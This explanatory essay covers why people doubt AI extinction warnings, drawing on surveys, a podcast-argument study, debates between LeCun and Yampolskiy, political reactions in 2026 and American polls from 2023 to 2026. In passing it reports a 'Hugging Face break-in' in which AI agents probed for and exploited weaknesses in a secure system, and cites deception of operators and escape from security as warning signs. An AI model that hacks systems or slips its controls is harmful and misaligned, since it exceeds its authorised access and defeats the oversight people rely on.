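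Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 31.2 percent of its sample disagreed with the statement, which came from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). An earlier Rethink Priorities survey, which is a better guide to the whole population, found that 59 percent agreed and 26 percent disagreed. Two researchers sorted the 342 critical comments from the newer survey by theme, counting each comment under every theme it mentioned.

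| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | Example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% | The changing climate will finish us off long before AI could |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | Governments using AI on their own people are the bigger danger |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | Siri can't even take dictation reliably |
| People will stay in control | 8.8% | AI only does what people program it to do |
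| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | AI can improve daily life if we use it properly |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% | AI has no emotions, so it has no reason to take over |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | These people watch too many films |
| AI has no body | 0.6% | AI would need a physical presence to take over |

Many people in the largest group objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which some took to mean that AI was just as bad. Some of these people may have been rejecting the comparison more than the warning, since a person who finds it extreme could still want strict laws on AI. Others named problems that the statement doesn't mention, above all climate change. Among participants younger than the median age, 43.3 percent wrote that other problems came first, compared with 27.8 percent of the older ones. Rethink Priorities had not predicted this gap and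 found it while exploring the data, so it may not appear in a larger survey.

About 80 people, or 7 percent of the whole sample, wrote that AI would not cause extinction. More may have believed this, because the researchers counted only explicit statements.

People who wrote that AI was not yet dangerous often treated this as reason enough not to worry now. That conclusion follows only if dangerous systems will not arrive soon and there will be time to prepare once they are close. Some people may have assumed both without writing it down. One, who had written a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, pointed out that 39 years had passed. This is a fair argument from experience, since a prediction loses credibility the longer it fails to come true.

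Later events have weakened the comments about control the most. One person inferred from the filters on chatbots that companies control exactly what their systems do, but the Hugging Face break-in is evidence against that.

None of the eight themes was about the motives of the people who signed the statement, and none was about China. Politicians and commentators often raise both, so public debate is a poor guide to what ordinary people had in mind in 2023. Rethink Priorities warns that the reasons people state may not be the real ones. Someone with several reasons may not change her mind when a campaigner answers one of them.

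### Where prominent speakers disagree

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied hours-long interviews with guests on Lex Fridman's podcast between 2018 and 2026. They used language models to extract each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, and to sort the premises into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. Two doctoral students checked 200 of these chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation.

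The podcast contained 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk. Koçak and colleagues paired each optimistic argument with each pessimistic argument by a different speaker, and the conclusions contradicted each other in 82 percent of the pairs. They then looked for the roots of each disagreement, the disputed points that did not depend on any others. About 40 percent of the roots were causal claims, 26 percent were forecasts, 19 percent were facts and 11 percent were values. Most of these disputes were therefore about what AI will do and why, rather than whether the outcome would matter.

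This counts against the idea that sceptics don't care about humanity's future. But the guests were articulate people who had agreed to a long interview, and Koçak and colleagues do not judge whether anyone's premises were sound or sincerely held.

Some guests also explained why the other side was mistaken. Six pessimists attributed the lack of caution to complacency or denial. In their view, people don't feel the danger because nothing like it has happened before, and researchers censor themselves because the risks are unsettling. Two sceptics blamed fear of AI on a century of stories about robot takeovers. Other sceptical arguments were that prominent men in science fear losing their status to a cleverer machine, and that belief in AI doom is like a new religion.

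Such explanations were less common than arguments about the technology. Ten guests argued that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future, which was the most common optimistic argument. The most common pessimistic argument, which 12 guests made, was that a superintelligence whose goals differed from ours would eliminate us.

Explaining why somebody holds a belief does not show that it is false. A sceptic who is avoiding a frightening thought may still be right about the pace of AI research, just as a scientist who dreads being outclassed by a machine may still be right that it is dangerous.

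### Telling denial from disagreement

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) separates denialists, who dismiss the dangers of AI as negligible, from sceptics, who accept that there are risks but doubt how large they are. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, warns about AI himself and thinks that nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. The paper sorts objections by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", under headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion", so it assumes that the objections are mistaken before it examines them.

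The paper's definition also describes what a person concludes but not how he reached that conclusion. Suppose a software engineer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that anyone builds superintelligence this century, a 10 percent chance that it would then escape control, and a 10 percent chance that it would go on to kill everyone. His estimate of the risk of extinction by this route is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.2 percent. He may be badly wrong about each number, but he has not avoided the subject.

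Denial is easier to recognise from how a person responds to new information. Someone with a reasoned objection can usually say what would change their mind, and their view shifts when it happens. The Engagious focus groups shifted in this way, taking warnings more seriously after they heard about the Hugging Face break-in. Another clue is a double standard of evidence, as when a person calls every forecast of catastrophe speculative but repeats forecasts that AI will cure cancer.

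Both tests also apply to people who give warnings. A campaigner who treats a year with no disaster as proof that the danger is hidden is not letting evidence count against his belief.

The available evidence on AI is not enough to establish how common denial is. Rethink Priorities collected a sentence or two from each person and asked no follow-up questions. The study of podcast guests will include hardly anyone who avoids the subject, because the guests have agreed to talk about AI for hours. A person can also have a good argument against the warning and also be afraid of the subject, and no questionnaire can reliably separate the two.

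### The charge that the danger is speculative

Yann LeCun said on Fridman's podcast that he expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, starting with systems about as smart as a cat, so engineers can add safeguards at each step. He compares this with turbojets, which decades of refinement made safe without a general theory of safety. He argues that humans want to dominate because they evolved as a social species, and that engineers have no strong reason to build that drive into a machine. If some systems do go rogue, he says, people can use the many well-behaved ones against them.

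Yampolskiy answers that permanently controlling a superintelligence would mean writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of errors for a century or more. No one has done this with any complex program, and it would be harder with a system that rewrites itself. He also argues that engineers could not learn from an existential catastrophe as they learned from failed turbojets, because there would be no second attempt.

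Koçak and colleagues found that the two men's disagreement came down to three questions:

1. Will AI improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up?
2. Could well-behaved AI systems undo the damage done by rogue ones?
3. Does the long history of people finding countermeasures to new technologies apply to a disaster that nobody survives?

Researchers can gather evidence on the first two, so LeCun's position is not a refusal to look at the problem.

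The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen finds warnings about extinction contradictory, because they describe a machine clever enough to destroy the world but stupid enough to follow a badly worded order. He also argues that they contain no testable predictions, which would make them closer to religion than to science. Eliezer Yudkowsky, however, does name an event to look for, a system that deceives its operators or gets past the security meant to hold it.

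The Hugging Face break-in partly matched that description, which weakens the claim that the argument predicts nothing. But people also detected and contained the intrusion, as one would expect from LeCun's account, so both men could cite it. An incident that nobody could contain would count heavily against LeCun, and years of more capable systems without one would count against Yudkowsky.

Another version of the objection ranks dangers by the quality of the evidence for them. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) puts harms that people can already observe above speculative ones, and concludes that the extinction warning works "less as science than as ideology", drawing attention away from surveillance and concentrated power. This ranking is sensible for harms that build up and leave time to react, but it works badly for a danger that would end humanity the first time it fully occurred, because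 the strongest evidence would come too late to act on. The paper also says Yudkowsky and Soares claim that any superhuman AI will inevitably kill humanity, but their book makes that claim about systems built with anything like present methods.

The computer scientist Michael Littman raised a practical objection in a 2015 interview that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote. He compared proposing specific safety mechanisms for future AI to designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars. His objection was strong then, but it is weaker now that engineers can study the systems that attacked Hugging Face, though the machines people fear most still do not exist.

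### A low probability and a large loss

Even someone who finds the danger unlikely may have reason to discuss it. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He offers the title as a slogan for this rule because he thinks scientists forget it in public debate.

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The night before, engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets had argued for hours that the cold could make the rubber seals fail, but managers overruled them. The physicist Richard Feynman, who took part in the inquiry, found that NASA's management had aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100.

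Price then looks for a limit on acceptable risk that might suit a danger to the whole species. He estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident in every 10 million flights and calls that rate a very crude upper bound. The software engineer put the risk of extinction at 0.2 percent, or 1 in 500, which is 20,000 times higher. By Price's standard, the engineer should take the warning seriously even though he expects it to be wrong.

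Price was answering the 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about AI doomsday. He objects that *Nature* could not have had enough expertise to rule out the danger, and notes that those raising it include leading scientists such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley. He doesn't claim that they are right. Experts disagree, but he thinks the burden of proof falls mainly on those who want to set the subject aside, because wrongly ignoring the danger would do far more harm than wrongly discussing it.

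Price's rule is also open to the objection, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, that such arithmetic favours whoever describes the largest disaster. Price accepts that the problem is real but thinks it doesn't arise with AI, because experts give probabilities of catastrophe that are far from tiny. His answer depends on those estimates being reliable.

The argument is persuasive about attention but much less so about policy. Discussing a 1 in 500 chance of extinction takes little effort, but halting a technology because of it would mean giving up a great deal. A halt might also create dangers, such as a war over who holds the remaining chips, and the same rule would apply to those. Price also does not answer people who told Rethink Priorities that other problems mattered more, unless they meant that AI deserved no attention at all.

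### Marketing and favourable rules

Some sceptics suspect a commercial motive behind the warnings. The *Nature* editorial claimed that talk of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) similarly calls extinction a "wishful worry", an imagined threat that overshadows present problems and strengthens calls for progress without regulation.

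US Vice President JD Vance had the opposite suspicion. In September 2026 he said it felt strange that leading AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them", and called this a bit of a Trojan horse, as The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails* reported. The concern is familiar in economics. If a safety law costs every company 20 million dollars a year, a company with 20 billion dollars in revenue loses 0.1 percent of it, while a start-up with 20 million loses all of it. The large company might therefore welcome the law even if it did little for safety.

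The two accusations could be true of different companies, or of one company at different times, but a single warning can't easily serve both purposes. Readers can test each accusation against the policy requested in the warning. The employees asked for government involvement in their July 2026 statement, as did Amodei in his September essay, so the complaint about avoiding regulation does not fit either warning. Vance's complaint might fit, depending on the rules, though a rule that applied only to the largest models would burden Anthropic and not a start-up.

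Warners also have evidence that their message can be bad for business. The prospect of slower AI infrastructure construction pushed stock prices down on the Monday after Amodei's essay, according to The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026). But falling share prices do not prove good faith, because a leading company could accept a smaller market if a slowdown also held back its rivals.

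Price advises ignoring attacks on a messenger's character unless they bear on the credibility of the advice. Attacks on people who warn about AI sometimes do. If a chief executive says his next model will be frighteningly powerful, listeners have to take his word, and his financial interest is a good reason for doubt. That interest matters much less when he gives an argument anyone can check or reports an incident others witnessed, such as the July break-in.

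The conservative site Townhall's *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (2026) adds that company heads have a record of false predictions. Its example is Amodei's 2025 warning that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within five years. Checking past forecasts is a good way to judge a forecaster, but most of those five years were still to come, so it was too early to call this one false.

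### Distrust of the messenger

Someone may believe that a speaker is sincere and still not want to follow him. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from spring 2026, discusses this more openly than most articles sympathetic to the warners. It describes a community of researchers and donors who for years preferred private meetings with policymakers to public persuasion. The crowd at a San Francisco protest against the AI race that March was mostly male and nearly all white.

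Some of the sharpest remarks in the article come from inside the field. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, said people would suspect something was wrong if the three biggest oil companies had all been founded by people worried about climate change. Richard Ngo, formerly of OpenAI, said outsiders find it hard to trust stated motives that lead to the same results as deliberately seeking power. Both describe a real problem, since fear of superintelligence helped inspire the founding of OpenAI, which then raced to build it.

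Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and trains content creators to explain AI safety, doubts that a movement in which people like him have no voice would produce a solution that benefits him. Someone with this objection could agree that AI threatens everyone and still refuse to let a small group in California decide what to do about it.

One reply is to find other messengers. John Sherman, a former television producer who now campaigns on AI risk, wants ordinary people to talk about it in their own communities. The commentator Anton Leicht is wary of a popular movement because he thinks a badly run campaign could ruin expert credibility, one of the warners' greatest strengths. He also fears that extinction would drop off the agenda once the movement took up everyone's concerns. Each may be right about a different audience, since parents at a local meeting and senators on a committee don't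 trust the same people.

### Slowing down and the lead over China

President Donald Trump told reporters on 13 September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins," according to Townhall. On this view, slowing AI development would give China the advantage in military power, medicine and trade, so the warning is dangerous even if the people giving it mean well.

The objection is strong against a country slowing down by itself. It is weaker against most of the 2026 warnings, which did not call for that. The employees wanted their government to support an international effort, and Amodei's plan included an understanding with authoritarian governments. The success of such arrangements depends much on whether each side could check that the other was keeping its promise.

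The strength of the objection also depends on how likely a catastrophe seems. In this invented example, two people score each policy by its expected loss to the United States, counting a catastrophe that kills everyone as 100 and letting China take the lead as 20.

| Policy | Doubter's chance of catastrophe | Doubter's expected loss | Worrier's chance of catastrophe | Worrier's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
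| Keep racing and stay ahead | 1% | 1 | 40% | 40 |
| Slow down alone | 0.8% | 20.6 | 10% | 28 |
| Slow down together with China | 0.3% | 0.3 | 5% | 5 |

The doubter's figure for slowing down alone is 0.8 percent of 100 plus 99.2 percent of 20, or about 20.6, so he will oppose it fiercely. A joint slowdown would gain him only 0.7 points over racing, so a small drawback, such as delayed medicines or a risk that China cheats, would put him off. The worrier likes a joint slowdown best, but would rather slow down alone than race.

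The two people agree on how bad a Chinese lead and extinction would be, and disagree only about probabilities. A campaigner who calls the doubter reckless, or a politician who accuses the worrier of helping Beijing, has misread the disagreement. Some real opponents also differ in their values, and might count a Chinese lead as 80 instead of 20.

### Doom talk and violence

Telling people that a few companies may kill everyone could lead somebody to attack the people who run those companies. Transformer reported that someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco early on 10 April 2026. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his bag with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk and reportedly posted 34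 messages in a public chat forum run by the campaign group PauseAI.

PauseAI condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Within two days police arrested two other people over shots fired at the same house, and Transformer reported that they had no known connection to the first man.

Transformer answers the charge of incitement by comparing AI with climate change. Activists have spent decades telling the public that the planet is at stake, yet oil executives have not faced the violence one would expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. The article adds that political organising gives angry people something to do other than attack someone. The comparison is imperfect, because climate change has thousands of contributors and unfolds over decades, while some AI warnings name a few companies and a date within the next few years, which gives a violent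 person a clearer target and less reason to wait.

A single attack cannot show how often warnings lead to violence, and millions of people have read them without hurting anyone. It also doesn't show that the warnings are false, since a true statement can provoke a crime. But people who issue warnings are responsible for their wording. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when recordings surfaced in which he said that the proper reaction to the AI race was to walk to the laboratories and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI development down.

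Some of the public approval of the attack had little to do with extinction. Transformer quotes people on social media who joked about the firebomb and asked how to help with bail. The journalist Brian Merchant thought they were angry at billionaires who answer to nobody. Campaigners would therefore not necessarily reduce the danger of violence by switching from extinction to economic grievances, as many now recommend.

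### Political dismissal in 2026

Amodei's essay calling for slower development came out on Saturday 12 September. Trump rejected calls for safety rules on three days in a row (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). On the Sunday he told reporters that "negative voices" were "bringing up things that won't happen". On the Monday he wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In the same post he claimed that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails*).

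Trump's statements combine several of the objections above. He predicts that the feared events will not happen, and makes an argument about China and a claim about motives. He also argues that the government already has enough criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and that his administration has used it to stop Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. EURweb's *Trump Says He's the AI Guardrail* points out that he was opposing much more regulation, not denying government a role.

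His claim about existing powers is the easiest to examine. Critics can ask which law would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and what happens under a less interested president. He gave no reasons for his forecast in the remarks Townhall quoted. The conspiracy claim is hard to reconcile with the facts, because many of the warnings came from the industry's own employees and chief executives, and some of those companies compete fiercely.

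Trump may have dismissed the warning for reasons other than denial. His administration had staked much of its economic programme on data centres, and The Korea Times reported that AI had become a liability for him before the midterm elections. He may also believe what he said.

Leading Democrats took the other side. Kamala Harris, the former vice president, called for a responsible slowdown, a federal oversight body and an international agreement that would include China. Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, said Amodei had admitted to driving down a dark, wet road with the headlights off, and accused Trump of nodding off. Koçak and colleagues warn that disputes like this one, now mainly about forecasts and causal claims, could become conflicts of identity, in which new evidence would change fewer minds.

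Labels make this more likely. Townhall wrote that Trump had landed "squarely against the doomers". The word "doomers" groups people who want a permanent ban on superintelligence with people who want better testing. By that usage, even the signatory of the employees' statement who opposed stopping would count as a doomer. The other side uses labels too. "Denier" reduces LeCun's argument about turbojets to a symptom of denial, and "normies", used in Transformer's headline, is a poor choice of word for people whose support the movement wants.

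## Opinion polls from 2023 to 2026

Pollsters were asking Americans whether they believed the warnings in mid-September 2026, while President Trump was dismissing them. In that year's polls, the share who gave a worried answer about extinction ranged from 27 to 73 percent. Much of that range comes from how the questions were worded, so a question that a pollster has repeated for years is a better guide to whether concern has grown.

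### One question since 2023

The polling firm YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) put the question to 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023, shortly after the open letter calling for a pause. The later figures in the table come from YouGov (2023), YouGov (2025) and YouGov's *AI* (2026). The exception is the figure for late 2024, which comes from a survey with very similar wording in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*

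| Date | People asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

Concern fell by ten points and then rose almost to where it began. The dip lasted for months, since YouGov also recorded 37 percent in March 2025. Each of the last three surveys polled about 1,100 people, so the margin of error on the difference between any two of them is about 5.5 points. The rise from 36 to 45 percent is therefore probably real, but the rise from 43 to 45 could easily be chance. The share of people who were very concerned was 19 percent in April 2023 and 18 percent three years later.

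These figures give little sign that the extinction statement of May 2023 frightened the public as a whole, since concern was three points lower that November than in April. The statement may still have raised concern for a few weeks in the summer. There is also no figure from before the warnings began, because YouGov first asked after the pause letter and Yudkowsky's essay in *Time* had appeared.

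The question is also ambiguous. Someone who thinks extinction by AI is almost impossible might say he is not concerned because it is so unlikely, or very concerned because it would be so terrible. Rethink Priorities removed some of this ambiguity in an April 2023 poll of 2,444 Americans by asking how likely extinction is within 10 or 50 years. But if YouGov keeps the same wording, people are probably about as likely to misread it each time, so the trend is more reliable than any single figure.

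The national figure can stay steady even when one group's answers change. In September 2026 YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that the share of liberals who were concerned had risen from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives had gone from 45 to 44 percent. If liberals were 30 percent of adults and nobody else had changed their answer, the 19-point rise would add nearly 6 points to the national figure, bringing it to around 50 percent, higher than in any survey in the table.

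Americans have also become more pessimistic about AI in general. The share who expected its effects on society to be negative rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 47 percent in June 2025, and was 46 percent in YouGov's April 2026 survey. The Pew Research Center, which has asked since 2021 whether people feel more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life, has recorded a longer rise in concern. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that concern is still climbing among young adults and that worry about job loss is rising too. Most surveys about AI, unlike these, capture only a single moment, according to Our World in Data, a website that collects statistics on global problems.

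### From 27 to 73 percent

The lowest 2026 figure comes from a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June, before the Hugging Face break-in. In that poll, 27 percent said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for the news site Politico between 13 and 15 September. According to the Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Most news reports quoted the combined figure of 63 percent.

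Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Ipsos polled 2,545 adults for ABC News and the *Washington Post* between 9 and 13 October. Only 33 percent saw a "high risk" that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

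| Poll | What people judged | Answers in the headline figure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May to June | How likely extinction is | Likely | 27% |
| ABC News, October | How high the risk of extinction is | High risk | 33% |
| YouGov, April | Their concern that AI will end the human race | Very or somewhat concerned | 45% |
| Politico, September | The risk that AI could destroy humanity | Moderate, significant or almost certain | 63% |
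| Quinnipiac University, September | Their concern that AI could potentially threaten survival | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity. In the poll that Jain describes, she would probably say that extinction is unlikely. She would probably call the risk moderate in Politico's poll but not high in ABC News's, and tell Quinnipiac that she is somewhat concerned. The same belief would count toward the headline figure in only two of these four polls.

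The results of the polls taken after the break-in are much closer when only the strongest answers are counted. In Quinnipiac's poll 38 percent were very concerned, in Politico's 37 percent saw a significant risk or near certainty, and in the ABC News poll 33 percent saw a high risk. About a third of Americans gave a strong answer that autumn, despite differences in how pollsters asked the question. The headline figures vary mostly because pollsters combine the strongest answers with different numbers of milder ones.

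The choice of verb can also affect the answers. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival, which people can believe while thinking the threat may never arise. YouGov asked whether people were concerned that AI "will cause" the end of the human race, so some who think it only could may have said they weren't concerned.

People also respond to the examples that a word brings to mind. Early in 2026 YouGov asked Americans about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and 41 percent were concerned. In an earlier YouGov survey that named nuclear weapons, about 70 percent were concerned that they would end the human race. Nuclear weapons are a technology, so apparently few people think of them when a question mentions only "a technology".

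Headlines can change the meaning further. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports fear, but Politico asked about risk, and a person can judge a risk to be moderate without being afraid. According to the title of Jain's article, voters think AI "could" end humanity and "don't care". "Could" is weaker than what they told the pollster, and "don't care" refers to people who did not choose AI as one of their two most important issues.

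How pollsters find respondents may also affect the numbers. Ipsos used a probability-based panel, whose members it selected at random. YouGov's panel consists of people who have signed up to answer surveys, and YouGov weights their answers to match the population. Some online respondents hurry through surveys and pick a dramatic option, so Politico's 17 percent may include people who do not really believe that the destruction of humanity is almost certain.

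### Extinction, jobs and misuse in the same polls

Comparing questions within one poll avoids many of these problems, because the same people answer at the same time. In April 2026 YouGov asked about 15 possible results of AI, showing each person a random ten. Of those asked, 81 percent were very or somewhat concerned about misleading deepfakes, 76 percent about the replacement of human jobs and 72 percent about harmful weapons. YouGov asked everyone separately about the end of the human race, and 45 percent were very or somewhat concerned.

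Extinction also came last among the five risks that The Pulse of NH lists from the October poll. Seventy-three percent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 percent that it would eliminate many jobs and 54 percent that it would increase economic inequality. Respondents were rating risk, so a low rating for extinction does not mean they think it would matter less. The hacking figure may partly reflect the Hugging Face break-in, in which AI hacked a secure system.

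Two questions on topics close to human obsolescence drew far more worry than extinction did. In April, 80 percent were concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making. In October, 62 percent (67 percent of people under 50) saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, nearly as many as saw a high risk of job losses. These questions cover the loss of a skill or a safeguard, which is narrower than losing all political and economic influence. Still, the results fit the Clearer Thinking survey, in which gradually handing over control ranked well above superintelligence.

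Americans worry more about people using AI to do harm than about AI doing harm on its own. Quinnipiac University asked which worried them more, and 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on YouGov interviews with 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September, asked about the two dangers separately. Most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others.

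Misuse of AI could also cause extinction, so Quinnipiac's 73 percent probably includes many people who were thinking of misuse rather than loss of control. A campaigner who cites the figure as support for the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book overstates what those people said.

### Standards, pauses and trust

Most Americans already wanted more regulation of AI before the warnings of August and September. In YouGov's April survey, 48 percent wanted AI to be much more regulated, 27 percent wanted it somewhat more regulated, and 4 percent wanted less regulation.

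Quinnipiac found in September that 91 percent of respondents considered it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. The word "guardrails" could mean almost anything, so it is easy to agree with. On a second question, 86 percent supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent were opposed.

Support for a pause depends heavily on the question. In spring 2023, YouGov told Americans that a thousand technology leaders had signed a letter asking for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and gave the leaders' reason. Sixty-nine percent supported the pause. In September 2026, Politico asked people to choose between pausing because AI is already "good enough" and continuing because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. Forty-eight percent chose the pause and 31 percent chose to continue. Quinnipiac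 offered four options, and 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down.

Some people who would otherwise back a pause choose a milder option when a pollster offers one, so the figures of 69, 48 and 30 percent do not show that support for a pause fell. Quinnipiac's two groups together make up 77 percent who want companies at least to slow down. CBS News also found a preference for slowing down, with very few people wanting to stop AI completely. Most also thought that the United States had to develop AI faster than China, so a campaigner who asks for a slowdown has to explain how the country could slow down and still stay ahead.

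In Politico's poll, 22 percent of respondents did not know whether they wanted a pause, a group that campaigners tend to overlook. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that the share was 16 percent among Trump voters and 13 percent among Harris voters, so people who voted for neither candidate must have been undecided much more often.

Seventy-four percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none. About half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity really believe it. These answers are compatible, because a person can believe that a chief executive is frightened by his own product and still not trust him to put safety before profit.

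Another 26 percent told Politico that the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. Hardly anyone had volunteered this objection in 2023, when Rethink Priorities asked people who disagreed with the extinction statement to explain why. The suspicion may have spread since, but people are also more likely to choose an explanation that a pollster offers them than to think of it themselves.

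### Who worries most

From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about AI, according to a summary of Pew's surveys reproduced in prorevnews' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). By June 2025 the parties were level, with 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats more concerned than excited. In the early 2026 survey about "a technology" ending the human race, 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans were concerned.

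By the autumn the gap was wider on most questions. The table's first row comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a survey for *The Economist* conducted from 18 to 21 September. The other rows come from the October poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post*.

| View | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 45% | 29% |
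| High risk of human extinction | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| High risk of people losing the ability to decide without AI | 68% | 63% | 55% |
| High risk of more economic inequality | 66% | 57% | 36% |
| The federal government is not regulating AI enough | 80% | 66% | 54% |
| Opposed to a new data centre in their community | 81% | 76% | 58% |

CBS News, however, found that views of AI did not closely follow party. YouGov conducted both this survey and the one for *The Economist*, and finished the first on the day it began the second, so the wording may explain the difference. Democrats are much more likely than Republicans to choose the strongest answer, such as "very serious" or "high risk", but many Republicans choose a milder worried answer. In Politico's poll, 70 percent of Harris voters and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. In each group, 17 percent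 thought it almost certain.

Party also explains little about how concerned any one person is. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern, and its full statistical model, which included several personal characteristics, explained only 8 percent of the differences between people. The survey was small and took place before most of the partisan arguments of 2026.

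The reversal may have happened because people worry more about a powerful technology when the party they oppose is in government. Republicans were more concerned under President Biden, and Democrats caught up and overtook them under President Trump. Politicians also gave their supporters clearer signals in September 2026. Trump dismissed the danger, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban superintelligence, and the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes", as Common Dreams reported. Concern among conservatives fell only from 45 percent in 2023 to 44 percent, so if Trump's remarks had an effect, it may have been to keep conservatives from becoming as worried as liberals did.

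Most Republicans would oppose a new data centre in their community, but only about a quarter see a high risk of extinction from AI. This supports the view in Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* that fear of extinction and opposition to data centres are separate objections to the same industry. Campaigners therefore can't infer from a town's opposition to a data centre that its residents also fear superintelligence.

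The relationship between using AI and worrying about it also seems to have changed. In the early YouGov survey that asked about nuclear weapons, 63 percent of people who used AI tools often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. In late 2024, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were also more concerned than average. But a spring 2026 survey by Chapman University found that people who use AI a lot worry about it less, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). Perhaps the regular users of 2023 were people who followed the subject closely, including the warnings, while by 2026 many office workers were using AI to write emails. The surveys also measured different things, since Chapman asked about fears such as damage to politics and the economy.

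### Warnings, the break-in and other causes

Before the September polls, Americans had two months of unsettling news about AI, from the Hugging Face break-in to Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace. Politico began its interviews the day after the essay came out. The day after the interviews ended, The Express Tribune carried a report that OpenAI's agents had been probing Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the break-in.

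Concern had already grown before that summer, so the 63 and 73 percent figures may not be due only to what happened then. YouGov's figure for extinction rose from 36 to 45 percent between late 2024 and April 2026. Pew interviewed people for its latest survey between 22 and 28 June, as McClain and Park note, and concern was already higher than in earlier years. In Chapman's survey, also from the spring, fears about AI entered the ten most common fears for the first time, with harm to the political process third and harm to the economy seventh.

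One comparison spans the summer. In September, 53 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac University that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The question was about daily life, so concern about extinction may have risen without affecting the answers. But the result is a reason to doubt that the break-in and the warnings made Americans more pessimistic about AI in general.

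Even regular polling would also have trouble separating the effect of the break-in from that of the warnings. Suppose a pollster had asked the same question throughout the year and found 45 percent concerned in June, 47 percent in late August and 58 percent in late September. Part of the 11-point rise in September could still be due to the break-in, because Amodei used it as one of his main arguments and might have written a milder essay without it. Many people may also have learned of the break-in only through the warnings. Most participants in the second round of the Engagious focus groups, held weeks after the break-in, had never heard of it.

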